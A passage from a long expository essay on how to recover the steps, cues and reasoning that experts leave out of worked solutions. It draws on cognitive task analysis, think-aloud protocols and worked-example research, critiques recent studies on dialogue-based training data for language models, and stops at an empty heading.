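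Sullivan and colleagues tried to rule out a related possibility, that surgeons hold back details to avoid overloading a beginner. They asked for a full account twice, once during the procedure and once afterwards without the pupil. This only partly addresses the problem, because asking surgeons to be thorough doesn't change what they think the listener knows, and the second listener was a researcher from the same department. The cricothyrotomy study gives slightly better evidence. Its figures add up to about 18 of the 46 items described while teaching, and 20 when the experts recalled the procedure in the interview. Having a new listener and free hands made almost no difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that experts omit steps because they are busy or want to spare the beginner. The rise to 31 items under prompting could have come from experts retrieving buried steps, or from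 realizing that the listener didn't know them.

Other observations would better separate the two explanations. If assumptions about the reader are to blame, the same expert should omit far less when writing for someone who doesn't know the method and will follow the text literally. If automaticity is to blame, changing the reader should make little difference. People with more practice should also omit more, even when they all have the same picture of the reader, and the missing items should be the most practised ones, whether or not the reader knows them. The colonoscopy paper can't settle this because it reports each surgeon's total but not which items each one missed. An auditor should therefore record the marks for each item.

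After the audit, the auditor can ask about each missing item without supplying the answer: "How did you get from this line to the next?" An expert who replies at once had the step available and left it out. One who has to work through a fresh example to find out, or whose explanation doesn't match what they then do, was probably no longer aware of it. In the square-root audit, most teachers could probably say at once what happened to x = 2, but some could not say why they squared when they did. The auditor would then have to get item 8 from an interview focused on cues.

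## Recovering the cues experts act on

A complete list of actions can still leave a learner stuck, because it doesn't include what the expert saw that made each action right. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) gives an example. Everyone agrees that firefighters should leave when the roof is about to collapse, but the rule is useless to a novice who can't tell when that is. "Square both sides" has the same weakness, because the learner also needs to know to wait until the root is alone on one side.

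### Recognising the situation

To learn how fire commanders choose between options under time pressure, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult or unusual incidents. In these accounts the researchers found 156 decision points, moments when the commander could have done something else. The commanders made 78% of these decisions in less than a minute, and rarely felt that they had made a decision.

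Klein and his colleagues explained this with the recognition-primed decision model. The expert first recognises the situation as a familiar type, and so knows which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what people typically do. In an emergency the expert may simply take the typical action. With a little more time, the expert imagines carrying it out, looks for problems, and then adjusts it or moves on to the next most typical action. The expert considers options one at a time rather than comparing them.

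One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was lying face down across the supports of a road sign above a highway. He thought of the standard harness, which fastens from the front, imagined turning her over to attach it, and decided it was too dangerous. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason, then settled on a firefighter's ladder belt, which buckles from behind. All this took less than a minute. But the belt was too big, and she slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Recognition had quickly given him a workable plan, but not the best one, and he realised only afterwards that he should have used a rope.

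Expectations matter most when they fail. In another incident, a crew sprayed water on what seemed to be the centre of a house fire. The water had little effect, and the house grew very hot but was strangely quiet. The officer in charge ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed within a minute. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues infer that the mismatch itself was the cue, because heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together. A solver who becomes suspicious when √129 turns up in a school exercise is reacting to a similar mismatch. Someone who doesn't expect a tidy answer has no reason to be suspicious, so a solution that omits the expert's expectations also omits part of what learners need to detect errors.

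### How the researchers counted

Klein and colleagues classed 127 of the 156 decisions (81%) as matches to something familiar. Of these, 124 were matches to a general type and 3 were matches to a particular incident the commander remembered. Commanders compared options in 18 cases (12%) and had to invent an option in the other 11 (7%).

These shares depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. When a commander couldn't think of an alternative, the interviewers suggested one, sometimes one that only a foolish novice would try, and still counted the moment as a decision. This probably raised the share of decisions made without comparison. The researchers inferred much of the coding and did not measure whether two people coding separately would agree, although other team members reviewed every account. On the other hand, the interviewers asked about deliberate comparison first and looked for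 other explanations only when they found no comparison.

The share also fell when the situation was unfamiliar. Three of the incidents came from a week-long fire at an oil pumping station, which was beyond the local crews' experience, and only 10 of the 22 decisions in those incidents were matches. Recognition therefore describes experts well when they face familiar problems, but less well when the kind of problem is new to them.

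Experts in academic subjects also recognise types of problem. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked physics doctoral students and undergraduates to sort mechanics problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to sort by surface features, such as whether a problem involved a ramp or a spring. The doctoral students sorted by the principle needed for the solution, so they could group a ramp problem with a spring problem if both required conservation of energy. A written solution usually starts with the energy equation, after the expert has already classified the problem.

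In algebra, a beginner might group √(x+7) = x−5 with every other equation that contains a root sign. A teacher might group it with x/(x−3) = 3/(x−3), which has no root sign but also produces a false solution. (Multiplying by x−3 gives x = 3, which makes both denominators zero.) Someone commissioning solutions can ask experts to sort problems into groups and name each group. The names provide a quick first list of what the experts look for.

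### The critical decision method

Sorting shows which types an expert recognises, but not how the expert uses them while solving a problem. To study this, the fire researchers developed the critical decision method, an interview about one real incident. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes how it works.

The interviewer starts by choosing an incident in which experience made a difference, preferably a recent one. Routine cases are a poor choice because anyone with basic training can handle them. By this standard the square-root example is too easy for a teacher, and √(x+7) + √x = 7 would be better. The expert tells the whole story with as few interruptions as possible, and then the two of them build a timeline of what happened, what the expert knew at each point and what the expert did. For this equation, the timeline might read:

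1. Move √x to the right: √(x+7) = 7 − √x
2. Square: x + 7 = 49 − 14√x + x
3. Cancel x and simplify: √x = 3
4. Square again and check: x = 9, and 4 + 3 = 7

Next the interviewer goes back to each decision point and asks what the expert noticed, what the goal was, what else was possible and what a less experienced person might have done. At line 1 the teacher might explain that squaring with both roots on the same side would have left a product of roots. The interviewer also asks about any moment when the expert's view of the situation changed, such as when x disappeared from both sides in line 3.

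The last questions are "what if" questions, such as "What if the right-hand side had been −7?" A teacher would probably answer that there is nothing to solve, since two square roots can't add up to a negative number. This answer shows that the teacher looks at the sign of the other side before squaring anything, a cue that is missing from the timeline. Asking the same question about the original example, with −4 in place of x−5, would also reveal this cue.

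The interviewer collects the answers into a critical cue inventory, a list of the cues experts used and what they inferred from each one. Klein and MacGregor admit that cues were particularly hard to obtain for decisions based on recognition, and easier when the expert had had time to deliberate. The work is also slow, since the fireground interviews generally took two hours and coding each incident took another three to seven.

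### A shorter method for non-specialists

Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997), in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, produced a simpler version for course designers in the US Navy, who had little time and no training in psychology. It has three interviews and a table:

- In the task diagram, the expert divides the task into three to six steps and says which ones need difficult thinking. The remaining interviews concentrate on those.
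- In the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks for examples of particular kinds of expertise, such as noticing something that others would miss, spotting an anomaly or knowing when equipment is misleading. For each example, the expert describes the cues and strategies and says why a novice would find it hard.
- In the simulation interview, the expert works through a prepared scenario, then explains the main events: the action taken, the situation assessment behind it, the cues, and the likely errors. Giving everyone the same scenario makes it easy to compare experts.
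- The cognitive demands table brings together the results from several experts.

For the square-root example, the table might look like this:

| Difficult element | Why it is difficult | Common error | Cue and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding when to square | Squaring is possible at any point | Squaring √(x+7) + 5 = x as it stands | Root alone on one side: square. Otherwise, isolate it first |
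| Knowing that the candidates need a test | Both 9 and 2 satisfy the quadratic | Answering "9 and 2" | Both sides have been squared: test in the original equation |
| Suspecting a slip | A wrong expansion can look tidy | Writing x² − 25 for the square of x − 5 | √129 in a school exercise: recheck the expansion |

Beginners can quickly learn to run these interviews. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, describes a test with 23 psychology graduate students new to cognitive task analysis. After a six-hour workshop, they interviewed firefighters or naval electronic warfare technicians and wrote training materials. Raters found that students using the method could produce relevant and accurate material about the thinking behind the task. The raters did not assess whether anyone learned more from it.

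### Cues that the textbooks lacked

The best-known use of the critical decision method is in neonatal intensive care. For *Critical Decision Method*, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed nurses who recognised infections in premature babies and often attributed this to intuition. The interviews identified specific cues the nurses were using, some of which were missing from the training literature. Militello reports that an independent group of nurses judged findings from this line of research accurate, useful and specific.

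Some of these cues are hard to teach because no single one means much. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, studied how nurses recognise necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of newborns. Any of several small changes may be an early sign, but all of them are likely to appear at some point in a baby's stay anyway. Experienced nurses track the changes over time and look for clusters. The nursing literature did little to teach this skill, and a list of separate warning signs would not have been enough.

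*From beginner to expert*, a study based on interviews with critical care nurses and observation of their work, found that nurses at different levels of skill noticed and responded to different things in the same kind of setting. Telling a beginner to "watch the patient carefully" would therefore not make them notice what an expert notices.

A hospital project turned recovered cues into training on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Militello and a team in Cincinnati interviewed 14 physicians, from interns to senior staff, and collected 23 incidents. At least two analysts extracted the cues from each incident, then met to agree on a list. The resulting simulations included a patient whose illness first looked like simple fluid loss and another with a heart-rhythm disorder that could be mistaken for sepsis. Contrasts like these stop learners from giving the same answer every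 time. Writers of algebra solutions can create a similar contrast by placing √(x+7) = x−5 next to √(x+7) = 4, where squaring adds no false solution.

The evidence that these simulations capture expertise is weaker than Militello suggests. In a trial with 18 physicians, the odds of recognising sepsis were 2.6 times as high for experts as for novices, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the experts may have been no better. Teaching staff later said that junior doctors had improved, which is encouraging but only their opinion.

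### Whether experts remember or reconstruct

All these interviews rely on memory. Of the 32 fireground incidents, 11 were more than three years old when the officers described them. An officer might sincerely report what a good commander would have seen rather than what he saw. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe their own mental processes and give plausible explanations instead.

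Hutton and Militello (2000), in *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)*, reply that verbal reports are no more or less problematic than other methods. But different methods have different weaknesses, and verbal reports are most likely to fail where the expert's skill has become automatic. Klein and colleagues claim more modestly that such reports are a good source of hypotheses. Militello also cites research in which people described incidents in the same way three and five months after the first interview. Their accounts were stable, but they could still have been mistaken.

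Video-cued recall reduces the burden on memory by having experts watch a recording of their own performance, ideally soon afterwards, and say what they were noticing at each point. The recording shows what happened and in what order, so an interviewer can check whether a supposed cue was present. It can't show what the expert was thinking, and an expert who knows how the case ended may still describe the beginning in light of that knowledge. For written mathematics, a video of the page would show pauses and crossings-out, which are good places to ask questions.

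A commissioner can also test a reported cue by changing it. If a teacher says they square both sides because the root stands alone, they should isolate the root first when given √(x+7) + 5 = x in a mixed set of problems. If the behaviour doesn't change with the cue, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete. Agreement between experts is a weaker check, but it helps to remove personal habits. Saravanan, Jones and colleagues (*Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method to derive nursing student training requirements*) combined critical decision interviews with a Delphi study, a procedure for reaching consensus among experts, to design sepsis training for nurses.

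Klein and MacGregor couldn't ask experts to think aloud while they worked, because nobody can schedule an unusual emergency and commanders are unwilling to give a commentary during one. Neither obstacle applies to algebra, so experts can be asked to think aloud as they solve a problem.

### Writing the cue into the solution

Once the interviewer has a cue, adding it to the solution usually takes only a clause: "Because the root stands alone on the left, square both sides." The wording has to be narrow enough to exclude the wrong cases. "Because there is a root, square both sides" would lead the learner to square √(x+7) + 5 = x before isolating the root.

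A good entry also describes what should happen next. Commanders in the fire study knew that smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the centre of the fire. When it didn't, they knew they were aiming at the wrong place. An algebra entry could similarly say, "After squaring, no root should remain. If one does, go back and isolate it first." These two short sentences give the learner a way to detect the error and a step to return to.

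Some cues are hard to convey in words. One commander judged from the spongy feel of a roof that a fire was burning beneath him, and Klein and colleagues say that no description can convey that feeling. Novices think all roofs feel spongy, and learn the difference only by walking on both spongy and solid ones. In the examples that Militello and colleagues collected, a mechanic runs a hand along a tyre to feel for ridges, and firefighters in a dark building hold their breath to listen for a victim's breathing. The Cincinnati team had to wrap a mannequin's hands and feet in ice so that trainees could feel the cold skin of a child with poor circulation.

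A learner that has only text can't touch the mannequin, but the writer can still name the cue, describe what it indicates and give a test that doesn't depend on the feeling. School algebra needs this less often, but a teacher who looks at x² − 11x + 18 and sees 9 and 2 relies on similar perception. "Look for two numbers with sum 11 and product 18" is slower than what the teacher did, but a learner can follow it.

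## Recording reasoning while the problem is being solved

An interview about a past decision depends on the expert's memory, and people remember their reasoning as neater than it was. Recording experts before they know how a problem will turn out reduces this distortion. In a think-aloud protocol, the solver says thoughts aloud as they occur, and the recording preserves their order.

Suppose a teacher solves the square-root example, √(x+7) = x−5, with a microphone on. The finished solution has the usual four lines. An invented but plausible protocol might run beside it like this:

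| Finished solution | What the teacher said |
|---|---|
| x + 7 = x² − 10x + 25 | "Root's on its own, square it. x plus seven. x squared, twenty-five... no, minus ten x, plus twenty-five." |
| x² − 11x + 18 = 0 | "All over. Eleven x. Eighteen." |
| (x − 9)(x − 2) = 0 | "Three, six... no. Nine and two." |
| x = 9 | "Nine. Four, four, okay. Two... three, minus three. No. Nine." |

The recording includes a slip and its correction, a rejected pair of factors, and the test of both candidates, all of which the written solution omits. The teacher also states the cue for squaring, in four words, but doesn't explain the test. A learner hears the teacher reject 2 and still can't tell how correct algebra produced a wrong number.

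A questioner could ask about that afterwards, and the teacher might answer that squaring loses the sign. The questioner could then ask what would happen with 5−x on the right. Squaring gives the same quadratic and the same two candidates, but now 2 works (3 on both sides) and 9 fails (4 on the left, −4 on the right). So the quadratic alone doesn't determine which candidate to keep. Of the three records, this dialogue explains the check best, but the teacher may not have thought of any of it while solving the problem.

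### Thinking aloud and explaining

The psychologists Ericsson and Simon (1998) describe the standard procedure in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*. Solvers are told to concentrate on the task and only voice their thoughts, without describing or explaining them to anyone. Students in particular find this hard because they expect to explain themselves, so the session starts with simple practice tasks.

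One practice task is to multiply 24 by 36 mentally. A good protocol consists of fragments such as "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four" and "seven twenty". Someone who knows long multiplication can rebuild the rest: 4 × 6 is 24, so carry the 2; 4 × 3 plus 2 is 14, which makes 144; 20 × 36 is 720; and the total is 864. If the solver falls silent, the observer says only "keep talking", and never asks for reasons during the task.

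Ericsson and Simon describe thinking as a sequence of thoughts with processing between them. On their account, voicing a thought already in mind does not change the sequence. Explaining adds work, because the solver has to unpack each thought, make clear what it refers to, and check that a listener could follow. It also pushes people towards orderly methods that are easier to describe. A teacher who has to justify every line might formally substitute both candidates, although when working alone they would glance at x−5 and see that 2 is too small.

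Researchers can test the theory by comparing people who speak while solving problems with people who solve the same problems in silence. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 such studies, with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had a correlation of −0.03 with performance, which they could not distinguish from zero. People who described or explained their thoughts performed better than the silent groups. Every kind of speaking tended to slow people down.

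Ericsson helped to design the method he was assessing, though the size of the sample makes the result hard to dismiss. Even if the average effect is near zero, speaking could still harm performance on particular tasks. Some studies have found that it hinders people in recognising faces or solving puzzles that need a sudden insight. Ericsson (2002) discusses such effects within the same theory and contrasts voicing thoughts freely with other procedures. That distinction is a reasonable defence when someone has had to describe a face in words, but it is less clear that it covers insight puzzles. Some mathematics problems also depend on one unexpected idea, and a buyer has reason to be a little wary of protocols for those.

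Explaining their reasoning while solving a problem can also improve experts' performance. Psychologists studying how people normally think have to avoid this effect, but it may be useful for producing good demonstrations, as long as nobody later treats the improved performance as a record of how the expert usually works.

### What the solver can't report

Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often invent plausible reasons for what they did. Their argument applies to some of these records more than others. One of their examples was an older experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to fix a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually brushed against a cord and set it moving. Many then solved the problem within a minute, but fewer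 than a third mentioned the moving cord when he asked how they had got the idea.

Ericsson and Simon reply that critics have lumped together very different kinds of report. Maier asked people for a cause after the event, and people who don't know the cause will guess. In a think-aloud protocol, people are asked only to say what they are thinking at the moment.

The reply is persuasive but limited. If the moving cord never entered a solver's attention, a protocol would leave it out too, so it would avoid the false reason but still not supply the true one. The reply also doesn't apply to a later dialogue, because "Why did you square there?" is the sort of question that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted.

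Ericsson and Simon accept that protocols are incomplete. Before interpreting one, they work out the ways someone with the solver's knowledge could do the task, then check which of these the fragments fit. The list of steps from an omission audit can serve the same purpose. Of the seven items the four-line solution omitted on a strict count, the invented protocol clearly contains three: both candidates, their substitution and the rejection of 2. It also contains hints of two more, the cue for squaring and the search for factors. It still lacks the term-by-term expansion and the rule that squaring makes a test necessary.

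Ericsson and Simon also dispute the idea that experts' thinking has become automatic. They report that experts voice plenty of planning, evaluation and reasoning when they think aloud. Their evidence comes from different tasks than those studied by the researchers who blamed automaticity for surgeons' omissions, so the findings need not conflict. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot, for example, gave chess experts unfamiliar positions and asked for the best move, which makes even a world-class player think. A teacher solving a routine quadratic has little to think about and so little to voice. Problems for recording should therefore be new to the expert and hard enough to take effort.

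### Where the time goes

A finished solution also omits how long each part took. In *Learning to Think Mathematically* (1992), the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld recovered these times from recordings of problem-solving sessions. He divided each session into episodes of reading, analysing, exploring, planning, carrying out the plan and verifying, and drew the episodes on a timeline.

Schoenfeld had more than a hundred recordings of high school and college students working on unfamiliar problems. In one session, students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stayed with it for the full 20 minutes, although it was clearly not working. When someone asked at the end, they couldn't say how the approach would have helped. Roughly 60% of the attempts followed this pattern.

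A mathematician's timeline for a difficult two-part problem, by contrast, showed that he spent more than half of his time making sense of the problem. He moved between analysing, exploring and planning, and often commented on how the work was going. He had plenty of unpromising ideas too, but he dropped them quickly.

One mathematician can't represent the whole profession, and deciding where "exploring" ends and "planning" begins takes judgment. The contrast is still useful to anyone who buys solutions. The mathematician's written proof would record the plan that worked and very little from the first half of the session. The students could have written a tidy page of algebra that didn't show they had never stopped to ask where it was leading.

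Students can learn to question their approach while solving a problem. Schoenfeld taught a problem-solving course in which he kept asking them what they were doing, why, and how it would help. After the course, fewer than 20% of their attempts followed the old pattern of choosing an approach quickly and sticking with it whether or not it was working. A recording of an expert asking these questions is therefore useful to learners, even when the approach that prompted them fails.

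### Twenty dialogues against twenty written accounts

*BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) applies the idea of a later dialogue to training data for language models. An expert discusses one of their decisions with a questioner who knows enough to follow the subject but not enough to take the expert's skipped steps for granted. The questioner listens for gaps and sometimes changes an unstated assumption to see whether the conclusion still holds, as with 5−x above. The questioner also decides when to stop, because an expert would stop as soon as the matter felt obvious. An editor then cuts the questions and small talk from the transcript but keeps the hesitations and corrections.

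The two researchers tested this on judgments about fiction, such as how to handle a plot or a character in a detective story. The same expert produced 20 reasoning samples through dialogue and 20 by writing alone about the same topics. Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the samples from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from. In these average scores, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were really equal:

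| | Dialogue | Written alone | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the reasoning | 4.80 | 1.30 | below 0.001 |
| Information density | 3.02 | 4.07 | below 0.001 |
| Completeness of the chain | 2.91 | 2.63 | 0.26 |
| Unstated premises made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 | 0.86 |
| Assumptions tested by changing them | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.10 |

The gap in naturalness is very large, but the scoring guide nearly guarantees it. Samples scored high for showing trial and error, hesitation and self-correction, which the editor was told to preserve and which people rarely put in writing. The third and fourth rows matter more for expert blind spot, and neither shows a reliable difference. Zou and Xu suggest three possible reasons: the judges may have counted a technical term as an explained premise, this expert may explain unusually well even when alone, and the questioner had no special training. For now,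 the experiment shows that dialogue preserves the feel of live reasoning, but not that it recovers more of the missing steps.

The two researchers were also the two participants, and both knew what the method was supposed to achieve. Bo Zou (B) asked the questions, and Chao Xu (C) was the expert. Unlike the written samples, the dialogue samples were spoken and involved a partner, and they were also edited differently. We can't tell how much the questioner contributed because there was no comparison group in which Xu talked alone.

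The low agreement between the language-model judges is another reason for doubt. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored −0.01 for completeness and −0.06 for naturalness. Zou and Xu attribute the naturalness figure to almost identical scores within each group, but that explanation works only if they calculated agreement separately for each group. Across all 40 samples, judges who gave every solution in one group a 5 and every solution in the other a 1 would agree almost perfectly.

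A companion paper, *Creative Quality Alignment* (Zou and Xu, 2026), did fine-tune a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 100 dialogue samples of such data. Zou and Xu then gave the model 20 pairs of options for decisions in stories and measured how much more the context favoured the better option over the worse one. This preference grew after training (one-sided p = 0.041), while a similar test on factual questions showed no gain.

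The result is fragile. Zou and Xu tested the model at seven points during training and chose which one to report partly by its p-value. Of the other six, only one had a p-value below 0.05, and barely. A standard correction for seven tests would require a p-value below about 0.007. The trained model also assigned lower probability than the original model did to passages from published fiction. Most importantly for a buyer, Zou and Xu did not train a version on the expert's solo writing, so the experiment can't show that dialogue was the better purchase.

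In early trials, Zou and Xu found that a small model trained on about 100 dialogue samples kept producing dialogue even when the prompt asked for prose. They recommend adding a prose version of each sample to the training set.

### Inferring rules from what experts do

Another approach is to infer the rules from experts' behaviour instead of asking them for their reasons. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with mathematics tutoring for first to fifth graders. They started from real conversations that ended in a child's mistake, each with a reply from a novice tutor and another from an expert.

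Earlier research had used cognitive task analysis with four expert tutors to obtain the experts' own account, which has three steps: infer the type of error, determine a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4o to extract the experts' decision steps from 320 of the conversations. It produced eight, including "Acknowledge the Student's Effort" and "Ask Probing Questions".

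They then recruited people with no experience of mathematics tutoring and gave each group different guidance. Each person replied to five children's mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The last column shows how far the novices' average fell below the experts' replies to the same mistakes:

| Guidance | Novices | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
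| Steps from the model, without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Three steps from the model, with conversations | 94 | 0.46 |
| Any number of steps from the model, with conversations | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices who used the eight steps matched the experts, and their gap was 0.52 points smaller than that of novices who used the experts' own account, a statistically significant difference. Cho and colleagues conclude that experts know more than they can put into words, and that a model can recover some of this knowledge from what they do.

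The details support a narrower conclusion. About four-fifths of the advantage over the experts' account came from caring, and the difference in usefulness was not significant. About 60% of the replies in the winning group opened with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% in the group whose guidance came from the model without conversations. Expert tutors surely know that they encourage children, and their account includes encouragement, but only as one entry in a long menu of strategies. The eight steps read like instructions, whereas the menu reads like a researcher's coding scheme, so some of the gain may have come from better presentation.

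Similarly, when GPT-4o itself wrote the replies, general tips from a college's tutor-training page did about as well overall as the eight steps. But the eight steps produced more useful replies, which suggests that the conversations contributed something specific to mathematics. Eight experienced tutors also scored a sample of replies, and their ratings correlated fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (0.71) but less well for usefulness (0.54). The researchers did not measure whether children learned from the replies.

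The same approach could work on a stack of worked solutions. A model given many solved equations with square roots might detect that experts sometimes drop a candidate after squaring, and infer a rule about testing candidates. If the solutions showed only final answers, it would have less evidence and might infer a false rule, such as "keep the larger number". The method needs records that show the behaviour, so it makes recordings more valuable and doesn't replace them.

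### Choosing a record

| Record | Cost | What it adds | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished solution | Lowest | A dense, correct route to the answer | Cues, most checks, false starts, time |
| Think-aloud protocol | Slower solving, plus transcription | Slips, repairs, checks and pauses, in order | Reasons, and anything the expert did without attention |
| Later dialogue | A second skilled person, plus editing | Reasons, exceptions and answers to "what if" | The original order, and any certainty that the reasons are real |
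| Rules inferred by a model | Cheap once good records exist | Patterns that experts didn't mention | Whatever the records don't show |

The only detailed figure for the time required comes from the fiction experiment. Zou and Xu recorded their 20 dialogues in about three hours and report nine minutes a sample, including editing. But three hours divided by 20 is already nine minutes, which leaves no time for editing. Even at that rate, 5,000 samples would take 750 hours of conversation, or 1,500 hours of paid time for two people. As with the omission audit, it makes sense to record a few problems of each type first and use the results to improve the instructions for the rest.

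For those few problems, it is best to record the expert before asking questions. The expert solves an unfamiliar problem aloud, with a camera on the page, and then writes the finished solution. The questioner then uses the recording for video-cued recall, and finally changes one feature of the problem. Asking questions first would spoil the recording, because an expert who has just explained the sign problem will mention it when solving the next equation.

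The transcript should mark which remarks the expert made while solving and which came afterwards. "Three, minus three. No" is good evidence of what the teacher did. The later remark about lost signs shows only what the teacher can explain, though it may be more useful to a learner. If an editor blends the two, the later explanation will read as if it were part of the original reasoning.

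## Writing worked examples for human learners

Audits, interviews and recordings can produce more material than a learner can use. For the square-root example, √(x+7) = x−5, the expert's four lines have become a list of ten steps and decisions, with several cues, a slip and a conversation about lost signs. The writer has to choose what to include, and education researchers have studied this choice for decades, mostly in mathematics, physics and programming. They use "worked example" to mean a worked solution that a student studies instead of solving the problem, or before solving a similar one.

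### Why studying a solution can beat finding one

The research began when the psychologist John Sweller asked undergraduates to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69. *Cognitive Load Theory and Mathematics Learning* (Aditomo, 2009) gives the example of getting from 31 to 3 by multiplying (93), subtracting (24), multiplying again (72) and subtracting again (3). A computer did the arithmetic, and most students had little trouble. Every puzzle could be solved by alternating the two moves, but Sweller recalls in *Story of a Research Program* that very few students discovered this rule.

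The students could succeed without it. At 93, the target of 3 is far below, so subtracting makes sense. At 24, another subtraction would go below zero, so multiplying makes sense. Psychologists call this means-ends analysis. The solver compares the present state with the goal and picks a move that reduces the difference. Paas and Van Merriënboer (1994) argue that this search leaves novices little attention for the earlier states and the moves that went with them, which are what they need to learn.

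Sweller's explanation grew into cognitive load theory. Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, can keep only about five new items for a few seconds. Long-term memory has no such limit and stores schemas, patterns that let a person recognise a type of problem and the moves it needs. Building a schema and searching for a solution both use working memory. *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) argues that the two activities have too little in common for one to be practice for the other. A worked example removes the search, so the student can concentrate on the type of problem and the moves it needs.

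Sweller and Cooper tested this on school algebra in 1985. The first of their five experiments showed that older students remembered equations better than ninth-graders did, and were better at telling apart equations that looked alike but needed different solutions. In the other four, ninth-graders learned to rearrange formulas, such as solving a = ag + b for a. Subtracting ag gives a − ag = b, so a(1 − g) = b and a = b/(1 − g). Some students studied worked examples paired with similar problems, while others solved all the problems themselves.

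Studying an example took much less time than solving a problem, and students who had studied examples then solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. The fifth experiment controlled for time spent learning by keeping it equal across the groups. Matuschak reports in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving*, a set of notes on the experiments, that the example group took about half as long on similar test problems and made a fifth as many errors.

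The advantage disappeared when the test problems had a different structure. A student who had learned from √(x+7) = x−5 might do well on √(x+3) = x−3, which has the same form, and still square both sides of √(x+7) + 5 = x before isolating the root. Sweller and Cooper concluded that novices learn a few narrow schemas first and reach general rules only after a lot of practice on a wider range of problems.

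### How large the benefit is

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies of students from elementary school to university. On average, students taught with worked examples scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than the comparison group (g = 0.48). If scores follow a bell curve, the average student taught with worked examples would score higher than about 68% of the comparison group. Worked examples helped both when students were first learning a skill and when they were practising it.

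Most doubts about this result concern how widely it applies. In the 11 studies that Aditomo reviewed, teaching usually lasted one short session, and the test usually followed immediately in the same format. In one study, third- and fourth-graders learned no more from worked examples than from solving problems. Aditomo concluded that the research gave little support to the claim by some cognitive load theorists that students always learn less when they work things out for themselves.

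Critics have also objected that students who solve problems without any help are a weak comparison group. Tutoring software is a stronger comparison because it gives feedback on every step. *The worked-example effect* compared a standard tutor with a version that included worked examples and gradually removed their steps. Students in the example version learned about as much in less time. Koedinger, in *Practical learning research at scale*, puts the saving at 20% and notes that understanding also transferred better in one of the two experiments. McLaren, van Gog and colleagues, in *Worked examples are more efficient for learning than high-assistance instructional software*, likewise found no difference in what students learned but a large saving in time. Compared with a good tutor, worked examples mainly save time, though a student with only a textbook can expect a larger benefit from them.

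### When an omitted step helps the reader

Even if worked examples help by removing effort, research on how students read them suggests that filling in every omitted step may not help more. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) reviews a 1989 study in which Michelene Chi and her colleagues watched college students with no background in physics learn from worked examples. Most of the examples had steps with too little explanation. At such a step, some students stopped reading and worked out their own justification, which Chi called self-explanation. These students solved more problems afterwards, judged their own understanding more accurately, and looked for something specific when they returned to an example while solving a problem.

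Chi's study could not show that explaining caused the learning, because able students might both explain more and learn more. Later experiments compared students who were trained to explain with other students. In one, about 15 minutes of training on interest calculations led students to explain much more and score higher on problems that differed from the examples. On problems similar to the examples, students who knew least about the topic tended to gain most.

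Without training, most students explain little to themselves as they read a worked example. Alexander Renkl studied the explanations college students gave as they read, and found two successful styles. Some students predicted the next step and checked it against the page. Others worked out what each step was for and which principle justified it. Most students used neither style and read quickly and superficially. An expert who leaves out a step "for the student to think about" is relying on something most students don't do.

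Leaving gaps in a worked example can help students learn. Robin Stark replaced some of the text in Renkl's examples with blanks and told students after each attempt whether they were right. Compared with students who saw complete examples, they explained more, spent less time just rereading, and did better on problems that differed from the examples. An earlier study by Fred Paas found no difference between complete and incomplete examples, though it was not designed to compare them. Stark's students could see that something was missing, and the feedback corrected their wrong guesses. When an expert jumps from (x − 9)(x − 2) = 0 to x = 9, the reader gets no sign that a step is missing and no feedback. A student may not notice the jump, or may decide that the rule is to keep the larger number.

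The reader also needs enough knowledge to fill in a missing step. A student who has solved many quadratics can easily work out how x + 7 = x² − 10x + 25 became x² − 11x + 18 = 0. The reason for testing 9 and 2 is harder to work out, because the algebra is correct and gives no sign that one candidate is false. A student who doesn't already know that squaring can add solutions is unlikely to discover it from the written solution.

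An experiment by Mitchell Nathan and others also suggests this. Training in self-explanation helped students studying algebra story problems, but not students studying how to solve equations for an unknown. The researchers suggested that purely procedural examples give students little to explain. The four-line solution is one such example, and adding the cue ("the root stands alone, so square") would at least give the student a reason to think about.

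### Asking students for the explanation

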